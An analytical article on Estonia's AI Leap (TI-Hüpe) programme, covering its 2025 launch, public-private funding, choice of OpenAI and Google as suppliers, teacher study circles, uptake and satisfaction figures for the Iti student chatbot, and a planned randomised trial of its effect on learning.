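# Estonia's AI Leap (TI-Hüpe) schools programme

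## The 2025 announcement, the foundation and the choice of suppliers

AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian, where TI stands for AI) is Estonia's national programme for bringing artificial intelligence into schools. It gives students and teachers free accounts on commercial chatbots and trains the teachers to use them in their subjects. President Alar Karis announced it on 25 February 2025. The AI Leap Foundation, funded jointly by the state and private backers, runs the programme under Ivo Visak, a former teacher and school principal.

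The programme began in general upper secondary schools (gümnaasium, grades 10 to 12). In slides from 2026, TI-Hüpe reported that 154 of 156 such schools had joined, that about 20,000 students could use its student application and that more than 5,000 teachers had tools and training. By May 2026, 12,417 of the 19,674 invited students had opened an account. In September 2026 the programme expanded to vocational schools and to teachers in basic schools (grades 1 to 9), according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), but basic-school students still had no access to the application.

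### Tiger Leap and the students who already had chatbots

The name recalls Tiger Leap (Tiigrihüpe), the 1990s programme that put computers and the internet into Estonian schools. OpenAI (2025) dates the programme to 1996, while GovInsider's *Estonia to roll out free AI tools for school students* dates it to 1997. Many Estonians credit Tiger Leap with the country's later success in software and digital government. Siim Sikkut, a co-founder of the state's e-Residency scheme, told e-Residency that former Tiger Leap pupils now help lead every start-up and every government digital office.

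That claim is hard to test. Tiger Leap reached all schools, so almost any Estonian of the right age who now runs a company went through it, whether or not it helped them. Bardone and Forsler (2026), in *Education Futures in the Making*, also point to a wider cause. After independence from the Soviet Union, Estonia had to build its state registers and data systems from scratch, and in their view this work made Tiger Leap and the other digital projects possible.

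In the 1990s the state brought schools a technology they lacked, but by 2025 students were already using AI and the schools were catching up. Bardone and Forsler cite a large Estonian survey in which close to 90% of upper secondary students reported using tools such as ChatGPT in 2024. That figure alone does not show how often they used them or for what. OpenAI counted one active ChatGPT account for every four Estonian citizens, and listed tutoring and teaching, programming and writing as the main uses. Teachers had less access to these tools. Emma Loore Sinitamm, head of technology at Mustamäe Riigigümnaasium, a Tallinn school with 1,100 students, told The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* that she bought a single ChatGPT licence in 2024 for the teachers to share.

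### The announcement of February 2025

The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research announced the plan in *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025), a little over six months before the intended start. Karis, named by the ministry as the initiator, argued that AI had permanently changed the world and that education, like every other sector, had to adapt. He hoped Estonia would become "the world's smartest nation", with gains for the economy as well as for learning. Education Minister Kristina Kallas put economic competitiveness first. She promised heavy investment in teacher training because she believed only well-prepared teachers could use AI well in schools.

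Linnar Viik, a co-founder of AI Leap, was also one of the architects of Tiger Leap in the 1990s. He argued that schools could not ignore or ban new technologies and had to lead in applying them. He predicted that the people who use AI most cleverly, rather than those who use it most, would have the advantage in the job market. The three based their case on the economy and on the fact that the technology had already arrived, and none of them cited evidence that chatbots improve learning.

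The February targets were to give access to 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers from 1 September 2025. A year later, vocational schools and a new grade 10 would add 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers. AI Leap's later web page, *For Whom and When?*, splits the 38,000 into 10,000 students entering grade 10 and 28,000 in vocational education, and raises the first group of teachers from 3,000 to 4,700. It still gives a total of about 5,000 teachers, which matches the February figures but not its own, since 4,700 and 2,000 add up to 6,700.

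The ministry planned to train the teachers by autumn and then give students access to the applications in September. The teachers were trained first, as planned, but Eesti Elu reported that rules on minors' data delayed the students' access.

### The foundation and its money

The foundation did not yet exist in February 2025. The ministry expected agreement on its tasks, founding members and funding model in March, and a month after the announcement ERR News' *How will Estonia's new AI initiative change schools?* reported that the foundation would be formally created that week. The earlier Tiger Leap programme had also run through a foundation.

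TI-Hüpe's slides list Karis as initiator and patron. The ministry handles policy and infrastructure with an AI council, which Euronews (2026) calls the AI Advisory Council. Universities help develop the programme, study its effects and advise on ethics. The Institute of the Estonian Language contributes language data and tests of how well the models handle Estonian. Companies and founders provide expertise and money.

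Accounts of who leads the programme differ in emphasis. *Estonia* (2025), from Eurydice, the European Commission's information network on education, describes it as led by the education ministry. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2025) described it as a partnership between the President, the state and the private sector, and credited the foundation to the President's initiative.

The private sector helped design the programme from the start. The ministry named three entrepreneurs who had assisted: Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder of the money-transfer firm Wise; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Kaarel Kotkas, the founder of the identity-verification firm Veriff. It did not state what any of them would pay. TI-Hüpe's slides list the telecoms company Telia, Skaala Impact and Targa Tuleviku Fond as lead partners, among more than 30 supporters. The software company Nortal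 also announced its support, in *Partnering with Estonia's AI Leap*.

The state and private donors each pay half of the budget, with the state matching donations euro for euro. According to Ülemiste City, a Tallinn business district whose operator gave 3,700 euros, the state will continue paying provided that the private sector considers the programme necessary and contributes its share. This gives private donors some say over whether a programme in public schools continues, even though the ministry sets the policy.

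It is less certain whether donors have paid half. The news report *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout*, which draws on the Financial Times, gives a budget of 3.2 million euros for the first year and 6 million for 2026, when the programme was due to expand. Half would be 1.6 million and 3 million euros. TI-Hüpe puts private support at "over 1 million" euros on its slides, next to the statement that companies and founders provide 50% of the funding.

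The two statements can both be true, but only under certain assumptions. "Over 1 million" might be a heavily rounded-down figure for 1.6 million or more, which would cover the donors' half of the first year. Spending might have been well below the budget, since under the matching rule one million euros from donors would bring one million from the state, for a programme of two million. Or the total might leave out some contributions, such as work in kind. If the private sum is close to one million and the first-year budget was fully spent, the private share is less than a third. The slides don't give total spending or the period the private sum covers, so the 50% is best read as the rule for sharing costs, not a confirmed result.

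Most of the private half of the funding must come from large donors. A million euros from some 30 supporters averages more than 30,000 euros each, about nine times the gift from Ülemiste City's operator.

### From four American candidates to two

In February 2025, the ministry wrote that "negotiations have begun" with OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, and that it planned to involve others. It did not claim a deal with any supplier. Chadwick reported this in the same terms in *Estonia announces new AI initiative with OpenAI to roll out chatbots*.

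Other statements that spring went further. OpenAI announced on the same day that it would provide the government with ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions, along with technical support. It called this the first such deployment by a government for students nationwide. Anthropic's head of business development, Neerav Kingsland, supported Estonia's vision and praised its example in the ministry's release, but promised no product. e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025*, from the organisation that presents the country's digital state to foreign visitors, then described both companies as already part of a public-private partnership. Later confusion about Anthropic's role probably comes from statements like this.

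The foundation's list of possible suppliers had grown by the time its 2025 web page reported continuing talks with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others. For the summer, however, the foundation scheduled tests of only ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and it announced no plan to try Anthropic's or Microsoft's software.

The Estonian law firm RASK supported the foundation throughout the procurement that followed and prepared the contracts with the international suppliers. The only technology companies RASK names in its account of the work are OpenAI and Google. The Innovator reported that by October 2025, when Kallas presented AI Leap at the Tallinn Digital Summit, the programme had made deals with both companies for specially adapted versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. At that stage, teachers of grades 10 and 11 had access to one of the two, but students did not yet have access.

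Bardone and Forsler, drawing on their interviews and documents, describe the same sequence, in which the plan was at first to give everyone ChatGPT, and Gemini was added in the months after the launch. In October, the aim was for students, too, to choose between the two. The student application that reached schools runs on ChatGPT Edu. TI-Hüpe lists learning applications on both systems among its technical work, but its usage figures for students cover only the one on ChatGPT.

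Riin Saadjärv, the ministry's head of education technology, told The Innovator that officials had also looked for a European educational chatbot as an alternative to the American models but found none available. They opened negotiations with the French company Mistral AI, but she said its product in 2025 could not yet do what the ministry needed. She added that the list of partners remained open and that the ministry would negotiate as soon as a European model met its criteria. Her explanation does not rule out price or terms as further reasons.

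There is no comparable explanation for Anthropic. No source records a signed agreement between the company and the programme, or when or why their talks ended. The clearest later evidence comes from GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, a spring 2026 interview with Visak, which at first listed Anthropic among the developers of the student application. The editors withdrew this as untrue on 9 April. The correction does not rule out some other agreement, but one is unlikely because neither RASK's account nor the October report mentions Anthropic. Microsoft also disappears from the record without explanation.

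### The dispute over haste and necessity

The initiators' main argument has stayed the same since Viik's remark about bans. Visak told GovInsider that feedback to the foundation is split between people who want to automate teaching entirely and people who want to forbid AI in school. He said a ban is not an option because the tools are so easy to access. He argued that if schools do not steer the use of AI, "it's the market and the private companies that does it". He told Eesti Elu that schools could not wait for the technology to become perfect, because students were already using it in harmful ways. Sinitamm, speaking from experience in a school, also said that students use chatbots anyway and that she cannot block them.

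Critics have mostly objected to what the planners did next, not to the claim that a ban would be impractical. Ilona Tragel, a professor at the University of Tartu who works on language awareness and the learning of Estonian, told ERR News in March 2025 that "we have started from the wrong end". She wanted people to discuss what knowledge, skills and attitudes students now need before discussing how to teach them. The ministry's secretary general, Kristi Vinter-Nemvalts, saw the task as less drastic. She expected AI to change how people think about existing content more than to add new content, with tasks that students research with AI and then piece together in class. Diana Veskimägi, who heads the Association of Educational Technologists, shared some of Tragel's worry, saying that students' use of AI at the time was "not very learning-oriented".

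Bardone, of the University of Tartu, and Forsler, of Södertörn University in Sweden, studied how the decisions were made by interviewing twelve people involved in the programme, including officials, researchers, consultants and school leaders. They call their findings preliminary. The interviewees repeatedly described a sudden launch and a hurried search for experts. People joined through existing contacts more than through open selection. One participant said the September start left no time for gatherings "where everybody could have a chance to say something". Another described the reasoning behind the Tiger Leap model with some irony, saying that Tiger Leap had worked out so well that AI Leap would too.

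Entrepreneurs and technological optimism had marked Tiger Leap, AI Leap's predecessor, but researchers in educational psychology, communication and cognitive science came to dominate the AI Leap working group. Some of them saw themselves as a counterweight to Estonia's enthusiasm for technology, and one insisted that a scientific approach "needs time". Bardone and Forsler give them credit for this shift but object that the group's idea of science was narrow. They argue that it favoured measuring effects on individual thinking over studying how learning depends on relationships and the particular classroom, and that the group's scientific standing made its choices look more legitimate than the alternatives.

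According to Bardone and Forsler, the experts justified the programme by presenting AI as already present and as something schools could neither ignore nor blindly trust. Once people accept that description, guidance by experts appears to be the only reasonable response. One interviewee added that with every month of delay, students form new habits of learning and thinking, which are very hard to change on a large scale.

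Twelve interviews cannot show that a slower process would have led to a different choice, and the survey figure of close to 90% supports the initiators' premise. High use makes a ban hard to enforce, especially at home. But it does not by itself show that the state should buy chatbot accounts for every student, because schools could also change homework and assessment, or train teachers first and decide on student accounts later. Karis and the ministry chose to start in September 2025, which high use did not require, and the lack of time that the interviewees described followed from that choice.

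Conditions in Estonia also contributed to the speed. Bardone and Forsler observe that the country is small, has recent experience of rebuilding its state and can carry out reforms with relatively little bureaucratic resistance, with the drawback that decisions often pass through personal networks. In October 2026 Bardone discussed the programme, including why other countries might find it hard to copy, on the Education Technology Society podcast episode *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*

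## Teacher training and the spread to more schools

Upper secondary teachers started AI Leap about five months before their students. The teachers' programme began in August 2025, and students received the student application in late January 2026, after a change in the law. The ministry had planned a much shorter gap.

Teachers were behind their students in using AI. Piret Oppi, a programme manager at AI Leap, writes in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) that in late 2024, 47% of teachers had never used AI in their work. Ten months earlier, most upper secondary students were already using it to study. Kivi (2026), in *TI-Hüppe programmi rakendumine gümnaasiumi matemaatikaõpetajate praktikas*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, cites a lower starting point from TALIS 2024, the OECD's international teacher survey. About 35% of Estonian teachers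 in that survey had used AI in the previous year, and 78% of respondents named a lack of knowledge and skills as an obstacle.

Apolitical, an online network for public servants, gives another reason in its case study of the programme. Without guidance, the gap between students could grow, because those who already learn well can use a chatbot to get further ahead, while weaker students may let it do their thinking.

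### What teachers received

The programme opened with training on 21 and 22 August 2025. In slides from that October, Visak (2025) set out the plan for the rest of the year: monthly webinars for all teachers, an online course, workshops in schools and guides to using AI in particular subjects. Markeviciute's *A technorealistic approach to AI literacy in Estonian schools* also describes an online platform with videos, readings, self-assessment tests and a forum.

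Apolitical reports that every upper secondary teacher had free access to premium versions of both ChatGPT and Gemini from August, though that date is probably too early for Gemini. A Tallinn teacher who described the rollout in September mentioned only ChatGPT, and The Innovator reported in October that teachers had one or the other.

Principals are responsible for carrying out the programme in their schools and involving teachers. Nine regional managers covering seven regions organise seminars and meetings across schools. Apolitical reports that the foundation trained about 90% of school leaders by the end of the year.

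### Why the foundation relies on study circles

The foundation wants teachers to do much of their learning inside their own schools, in study circles. Colleagues in a circle meet once or twice a month to work out how to use AI in their subjects and to compare what has worked in their lessons. The foundation runs seminars on teaching methods for the circle leaders, who take the ideas back to their colleagues.

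Oppi's case for this arrangement starts with homework and marking. A chatbot can produce a correct answer while doing the thinking the student needed to do. A teacher who marks only the answer cannot tell whether the student understood the problem, checked the sources or noticed mistakes. Oppi wants teachers to look also at how the student reached the answer, including the student's questions, reasons, doubts and corrections. That requires different tasks, feedback and grading, and she thinks a school has to agree on these together because they depend on its idea of good learning. A single course could teach someone to write a prompt, but in her view that skill is far from enough. Visak told Õpetajate Leht that, according to the research literature, study circles are where a programme can really change a school's culture.

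Martin Saar, a chemistry teacher at two Tallinn schools and a former headmaster of one of them, was less convinced. In Eesti Elu's *How Estonia is Integrating AI Into Its Classrooms, from a Teacher’s Perspective* (2025), he said the plan sounded a little like "you do it". He teaches more than thirty lessons a week and has little time to do his own research. He wanted advice from someone who had taught with AI and monitored its effect on learning.

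Saar spoke only a month after the opening training, when most of the planned seminars and guides were still to come. But the seven upper secondary mathematics teachers Kivi interviewed for her 2026 thesis had similar needs. They wanted guidance for their own subject, practical examples and systematic training. Seven teachers are too few to represent some 5,000, though general advice is likely to fall short in mathematics, because a correct answer is weak evidence that a student understood the method.

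Part of Saar's request was also hard for anyone to meet in 2025, because few people had taught with these tools for long and even fewer had measured the results. Study circles let teachers begin without such experts, but a group of beginners may settle on poor methods.

### How many teachers used the accounts

The figures on take-up cover different dates and products, so they need some care.

| Date | Products | Result | Foundation's target | Source |
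|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | ChatGPT and Gemini | 59% of teachers had activated accounts | not given | Apolitical |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT and Gemini | 71% of teachers had activated accounts | not given | Apolitical |
| May 2026 | ChatGPT only | 3,895 of 5,174 invited teachers (75.3%) had opened an account | 80% | TI-Hüpe |
| May 2026 | ChatGPT only | 2,113 of those 3,895 teachers (54.2%) were monthly users | 60% | TI-Hüpe |

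The first three rows may not show a steady rise from 59% to 75%, because it is unclear what the earlier figures count. If they count teachers who had opened at least one of the two accounts, that share must have been at least 75% in May, so take-up was still growing. If they count accounts instead, ChatGPT alone may already have been above 71% in March.

The foundation narrowly missed both of its May targets for teachers' use of ChatGPT, falling about 245 short on accounts opened and about 225 short on monthly users. It comfortably beat its targets for signing up schools and inviting teachers. Of the teachers it invited, 41% used their ChatGPT account in a month.

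Apolitical also reports that weekly users among teachers rose from 1,456 to 3,523 over the winter. The second number is hard to accept as a count of individual teachers because it exceeds the number who had activated an account, which was roughly 3,480 (71% of Apolitical's total of about 4,900 teachers). Teachers who used both products may have been counted twice. A larger total would also remove the contradiction, but then nearly every teacher with an account would have to be a weekly user, which fits poorly with the 2,113 monthly users of ChatGPT in May.

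OpenAI, which supplies ChatGPT Edu, says in *The next phase of Education for Countries* that the product "now reaches" 4,600 teachers. That is about 700 more than the number of teachers who had opened accounts by May. The figure may refer to a later date, or to everyone with access.

### What teachers reported in the spring survey

The foundation surveyed teachers twice during the first year. It received answers from 1,117 teachers at 151 schools in November and December 2025, and from 880 teachers at 154 schools in April and May 2026. Oppi gives the spring total as nearly 800 and reports that 95% of them had started using AI in their work. TI-Hüpe's slides give the share as over 90%. Most used ChatGPT, and a third also used Gemini. Teachers reported saving an average of 1.8 hours of work a week.

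In spring, 71% of teachers said they had changed homework because of AI, up from 66% in the autumn. The share who had directed students to AI applications rose from 64% to 68%, and the share who had changed how they give feedback rose from 43% to 48%. The share who had changed assessment rose least, from 29% to 31%. With samples of this size, a two-point rise could easily be chance, so there is little sign of progress on assessment, one of the changes Oppi considers necessary.

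The 880 respondents were about one in six of the teachers invited to ChatGPT. Teachers who like AI may well have been more willing to answer a survey about it. The account figures are some evidence of this, since 95% of respondents had taken up AI but only 41% of invited teachers used ChatGPT in a month. However, some teachers use Gemini or a private account, and others may have taken up AI without using it every month, which could also explain the gap.

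The estimate of time saved is even weaker, because teachers had to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. The average also does not show whether they subtracted the hours they spent learning the tools, which earlier Estonian research cited by Kivi found to be an extra burden at the start. Without a comparison group, the survey cannot separate the programme's effect from that of the general spread of AI in 2025 and 2026.

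Oppi cautions that using AI often does not make a teacher ready to teach with it. Interviews from the same spring support her view. Helis Luks, an intern with the programme, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five upper secondary schools between February and April, as she describes in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026). The teachers used AI mainly to prepare their work and less often in lessons. Some were adapting their teaching to the technology, while others kept their old methods and tried to keep AI out of the classroom.

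### Schools where the circles did not take hold

TI-Hüpe reports that 67% of schools had active study circles by the end of the first year. The share with circles on AI may be lower, because two slides describe the 67% differently. In one, they are schools that had successfully started AI study circles. In the other, they are schools with learning communities, and 83% of those schools had circles on AI, up from 71% in the autumn. By the second description, about 56% of all schools had a circle on AI.

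Visak acknowledged to Õpetajate Leht that the circles had not gone as hoped in some upper secondary schools. According to the article, they succeed when the school's leadership supports them. Luks similarly found that the schools furthest ahead were those whose leaders had made AI use a goal early on. In some of the schools she visited, people did not know how to create an account, change a password or adjust an AI application's settings. Most schools had no clear idea of when and how to use AI, and the decision often fell to the individual teacher.

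Five schools are too few to show whether the leaders caused the difference. A principal may also adopt AI early because the teachers are already keen. Nine in ten school leaders had attended the foundation's training by the end of 2025, but far fewer schools had a working circle by the following spring, so attendance alone was not enough to establish one. For 2026/27, the foundation plans more work with school leaders on AI and on a culture of cooperation, along with advanced training for experienced teachers and educational technologists.

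Workload is harder for the foundation to change. In a risk assessment commissioned by AI Leap, the University of Tartu's ethics centre warned that the student application could add to teachers' workload and leave them tired of change. Oppi responds that teachers must have time and a safe place to think, experiment and learn together. For someone with Saar's timetable, that time would have to come from other duties, which a study circle cannot remove.

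### Vocational and basic schools from autumn 2026

Visak gave Õpetajate Leht two reasons why vocational schools joined a year later than upper secondary schools. The foundation did not know at first how well the programme would run or how much it could handle. The vocational schools had also only recently begun four-year courses with many more general subjects, which increased the kinds of work students tend to use AI for. He joked that some of their principals had been cross with him for not coming sooner, and said he knew of no vocational school that had not asked to join.

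The foundation planned to begin training vocational school leaders in September and to hold monthly seminars for circle leaders from November. Anneli Entson, director of the Pärnu vocational education centre, said her teachers had already used AI on their own, but unevenly. She hoped the programme would make their efforts steadier and more purposeful, but warned that teachers must not feel forced into it. Her school was merging with an adult upper secondary school that had taken part for a year, so it had some experience to draw on.

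TI-Hüpe still plans to add 38,000 students in 2026/27, as announced in 2025, but now expects 3,000 teachers to join with them instead of 2,000. The plan also includes up to 15,000 basic-school teachers, who were not in the original timetable. That is nearly three times as many teachers as the foundation invited to ChatGPT in the first year. They are to receive AI tools and training, and the foundation also plans an online course in teaching with AI. Eurydice headlined a news item of 13 November 2026 "AI Leap expands across general and vocational education". The plan's totals are places on offer and do not show how many of the new teachers have opened an account or joined a circle.

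According to Õpetajate Leht, some people regard training basic-school teachers without yet giving their students the application as a wait-and-see approach. Visak replied that "we are not blind" and that the foundation knows these students use AI on a massive scale. In a survey cited by Kivi, 74% of students in the upper grades of basic school had used AI to support their learning. In preliminary results from another survey, EU Kids Online, about two thirds of those aged 9 to 16 used AI.

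Critics of the delay can use the programme's own argument that students already use commercial chatbots, since most 14-year-olds now use them too. In the foundation's favour, a third of upper secondary schools had no active circle after a year of support, and most basic-school teachers are only now beginning. If basic-school students got the application now, they would have it before many of their teachers knew how to use it. How much they lose by waiting depends on whether the application helps people learn better than the chatbots they already have.

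## The student application and the evidence on learning

The student application, now called Iti, runs on OpenAI's ChatGPT Edu, but Estonia turned down the standard version. Jaan Aru told Busson and Jolie (2026, *Insights into Estonia's OpenAI rollout*) that Estonia wanted a chatbot that stops to ask questions, so that students keep building their own knowledge. Aru, a neuroscientist and psychologist at the University of Tartu, leads the scientific team that oversees and evaluates the project.

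### How the application differs from ordinary ChatGPT

OpenAI and the Tartu researchers changed the chatbot's behaviour with system instructions, directions in ordinary language that the model receives along with the student's messages. The AI Leap Foundation's development team keeps revising these instructions in response to user feedback, according to GovInsider. The underlying model is still a general-purpose one and makes factual errors, which students mentioned in Helis Luks's interviews.

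Apolitical gives the example of a student who asks for an essay about Greek gods. Ordinary ChatGPT writes a polished essay, which the student could hand in without reading. The student application first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. If it then works as its designers intend, it helps the student plan the essay, asks for the reasoning behind a claim and prompts the student to look for mistakes, so that the student does most of the work.

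Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how a good tutor behaves. The developers continuously test the application against them and adjust it when it falls short. The criteria include planning, explaining, catching mistakes, telling students that confusion is a normal part of learning, and suggesting ways to practise in a new setting. These tests check how the application behaves, so meeting all 19 criteria would not show that students remember what they studied.

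The application replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and keeps its replies short to avoid overloading students. Visak told Plantera, in *AI in education starts with a question, not an answer*, that the application also puts more weight on learning skills than on knowledge, because Estonian schools already focus heavily on knowledge. He uses "learning skills" to mean students' awareness of their own thinking, their beliefs about learning and their use of active study methods.

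### Whether guided use protects thinking

Supporters of the application want to stop ordinary chatbots from doing students' thinking for them. Visak told Eesti Elu that students have "delegated their thinking almost entirely to the machine" (*Estonia Among the First to Nationally Integrate AI into Schools*). He cites Tallinn University research that found about 85% of upper secondary students used chatbots weekly in 2024.

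An experiment from Tartu gives this view some support. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had final-year upper secondary students solve maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. A randomly chosen group had first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, but this did not reduce their reliance on ChatGPT. Changing the tool might help instead, but the experiment did not test a chatbot that asks questions, and a longer course might have worked better than a short text.

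Teachers' guidance may matter as much as the tool. In spring 2026, ThinkYoung, a think tank that studies young people, surveyed 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, including Estonia. Of the students without a teacher's guidance, 36% had AI do their assignments, compared with 18% of those with it, according to Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education. The survey cannot show that guidance caused the difference, since teachers who give it may differ in other ways.

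Critics doubt that students will use a tool that withholds answers. Visak raised the problem himself in 2025, before students had the application. He told ERR News, in *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, that students already had a device that answers everything, and that the programme was offering "a model that asks you annoying questions instead, why would anyone use it?" Aivo Vaske, an AI expert, told ERR News that students with homework to finish would turn to other models if this one did not directly help them.

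Visak told Eesti Elu that the programme was not trying to compete with the tools students use at home, because that would be pointless. Not competing makes the goal easier to reach but weakens the case for the application. If students keep giving their homework to ordinary ChatGPT and use Iti only when they feel like studying, most of the delegation that worries Visak will continue.

Martin Saar, the chemistry teacher, also fears that AI will widen the gap between students because the motivated ones will gain most. He saw a similar split when lessons moved online during the pandemic, as some students did better than usual and others got lost. A tool that depends on students being willing to answer questions could widen this gap, since those who most need to practise thinking are probably the quickest to stop using it.

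Some evidence also links frequent AI use to poorer results. Marina Lepp and Joosep Kaimre of the University of Tartu asked 231 students on a programming course how often they used AI tools and for what. Those who used chatbots more tended to have lower results, according to Research in Estonia's *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students’ academic performance*. On PISA, the OECD's international test, students who reported using chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science than those who did not, according to Park, who cites an article by Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director.

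Neither finding shows that AI caused the lower scores. Lepp and Kaimre used a rank correlation, which measures whether students who rank high on one thing tend to rank high or low on another. The correlation would look the same whether chatbots hindered learning or struggling students asked for help more often, and the second explanation is plausible in a hard programming course. The data on chatbot use also came from students' own estimates. Schleicher, too, warns against reading his comparison as cause and effect.

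The students in both studies mostly used chatbots that give answers, so even proof that these chatbots harm learning would not settle the argument over Iti. Supporters could cite that harm as a reason to offer students something better. The harm would count against the programme if Iti made students more comfortable with AI in general and they then used ordinary chatbots more.

### Take-up after January 2026

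About 900 students in ten upper secondary schools tried the application between mid-October and mid-December 2025. According to Apolitical, they liked getting questions instead of finished answers and valued the promise that their conversations would not train the model. Some raised the environmental impact of AI. Visak told Plantera that students enjoyed and trusted the application more, and that many worried about the long-term effects of their own AI use. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from the programme's side and include no figures.

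The application was released nationally in late January. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used it each week.

By May, 12,417 of the 19,674 students invited had opened accounts, or 63.1%, although TI-Hüpe's slides give 62.4%, perhaps from a slightly different count of students. The target was 80%, so the programme was about 3,300 accounts short. In a month, 5,705 students used the application, which was 45.9% of those with an account, against a target of 60%, and 29.0% of everyone invited. Teachers had only narrowly missed the same two targets with their version of ChatGPT.

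The March and May figures suggest that interest did not keep up with the number of accounts. In March just under half of the account holders used the application every week, and by May no larger a share used it even once a month. Either the students who joined later were less keen or some of the early users had stopped. A practical obstacle was that only 130 schools had signed contracts for the student application by May, compared with 154 for the teachers' version.

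In the same month, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. That figure matches the number of students who could get an account and is about three and a half times the number who used one in a month.

### What students thought of it

In the foundation's spring survey of students, overall satisfaction averaged 3.07 on a scale of 1 to 5, far below the target of 4.2. Students gave the application 3.21 for helping them learn better and 3.32 for giving answers that were easy to follow.

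Its net promoter score was -27.5, while the foundation had wanted a score above zero. Market researchers calculate this score by asking people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a product, then subtracting the percentage who answer 0 to 6 (detractors) from the percentage who answer 9 or 10 (promoters). Scores can range from -100 to 100. With 20% promoters, a score of -27.5 means nearly half of respondents were detractors.

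The survey had 182 student responses, about 1.5% of those with an account. That works out at roughly 36 promoters, 86 detractors and 60 in between. The slides don't describe how the foundation found these students, and annoyed or keen students may have been more likely to reply, so the scores are a weak estimate of what all users think. They are consistent with the low monthly use, though.

In the comments, one student praised the application for not giving away answers and compared it to an assistant teacher. The main complaints were that it asks too many questions, that its restriction to Estonian causes confusion in foreign-language learning, and that ordinary ChatGPT is better. In its slides, TI-Hüpe attributes the complaint about questions to a conflict between students' wish for quick answers and the application's teaching design.

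Luks's interviews with 22 students suggest that the design also had faults. Students said the application explained things well and made them think, but some found its guiding questions too simple. Its refusal to give answers got some students thinking and irritated others. If the questions are both too many and too easy, fewer and harder ones might satisfy students without giving up the principle. How much a school used Iti depended mainly on how well it had told students about the application and how interested they were.

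Luks also found that students tended to look down on AI use, whatever its purpose. Some feared it would make them stupid or make them look unable to cope alone. The largest group she describes cared mainly about results and trusted AI's answers, but still checked them. She was more worried about students who wanted results and used AI superficially, because they may not develop study skills or recognise false information.

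From March to May 2026, the programme held wider discussions with 950 students at 18 schools. These help explain why a student might avoid Iti, although they did not test it. Jezierski reports in *Students expect clear rules for using AI* that students described independent work receiving a lower grade than work done with AI, because the teacher could not tell who had contributed what. If grades are based on the finished text, a slower tool like Iti is the worse choice for a student who cares about grades.

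Students also thought it unfair when teachers used AI to make their own materials but forbade students to use it. They wanted written agreements, made with their teachers, on when and how much they could use it. Only 21% regarded something made with AI as fully their own.

*Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) reports that many students felt homework had lost part of its purpose. They suggested making homework voluntary and replacing some written work with oral answers. They said people choose chatbots for speed, but also because they fear making mistakes and a chatbot does not laugh at them. Iti could help with that fear, but it cannot change what teachers grade.

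For 2026/27, the foundation plans to make Iti's behaviour more flexible and to build the Estonian curricula into it. More flexibility would probably make Iti more popular. But if Iti also gives answers more readily, it might become more like the ordinary ChatGPT that its designers had rejected.

### The randomised trial

The University of Tartu is running a large randomised controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI to test how, and under what conditions, the application affects learning. The trial assigns participants to groups at random, which avoids a problem with the programming study, that weaker students may have used AI more.

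The public descriptions of the trial do not state whether the researchers randomise students, classes or schools, or what the comparison group receives. The choice of comparison group matters because the programme offered the application to upper secondary schools across the country from January 2026. If every participant has Iti and the researchers vary its instructions, the trial can show which version teaches better, but not whether Iti is better than nothing. If some students have to wait for access, they can still use ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial would measure what Iti adds to the chatbots students already have.

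Accounts of the study's size also differ. TI-Hüpe gives more than 9,000 students. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months, and OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month trial with roughly 20,000. The larger figure is close to the number of students offered the application, so 9,000 may be the number taking part in the study. Neither organisation has explained the difference.

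Low use could hide a real benefit. Suppose the researchers compare students who were offered Iti with students who were not, and only 29% of those offered it use it. If Iti raised users' test scores by a modest 0.20 standard deviations, the average gain among all students offered it would be 0.29 × 0.20, or about 0.06 standard deviations. A large trial might detect that gain, but it would look very small.

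To measure learning, the researchers combine standardised tests with students' chat logs and follow changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. Aru considers grades overrated and wants to track the learning process in finer detail. Much of the method comes from the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which OpenAI developed with Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. The suite has five parts:

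- system instructions, which set how the chatbot teaches
- classifiers, which find moments of learning in conversations stripped of students' identities and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors
- quality graders, which score whether the student reached the goal and whether the conversation followed good teaching principles
- longitudinal graders, which follow changes in the same student's conversations over time
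- standardised tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, which students take through ChatGPT before, during and after the period of use.

Of these measures, the tests give the strongest evidence of learning. The quality graders partly give credit for behaviour that Iti is instructed to show, so a chatbot that asks many good questions could score well even if it didn't help students remember more later. A comparison group without Iti would also have no such conversations to grade. OpenAI says the suite can include exam scores and classroom observations where partners provide them, which would give a check independent of the chatbot.

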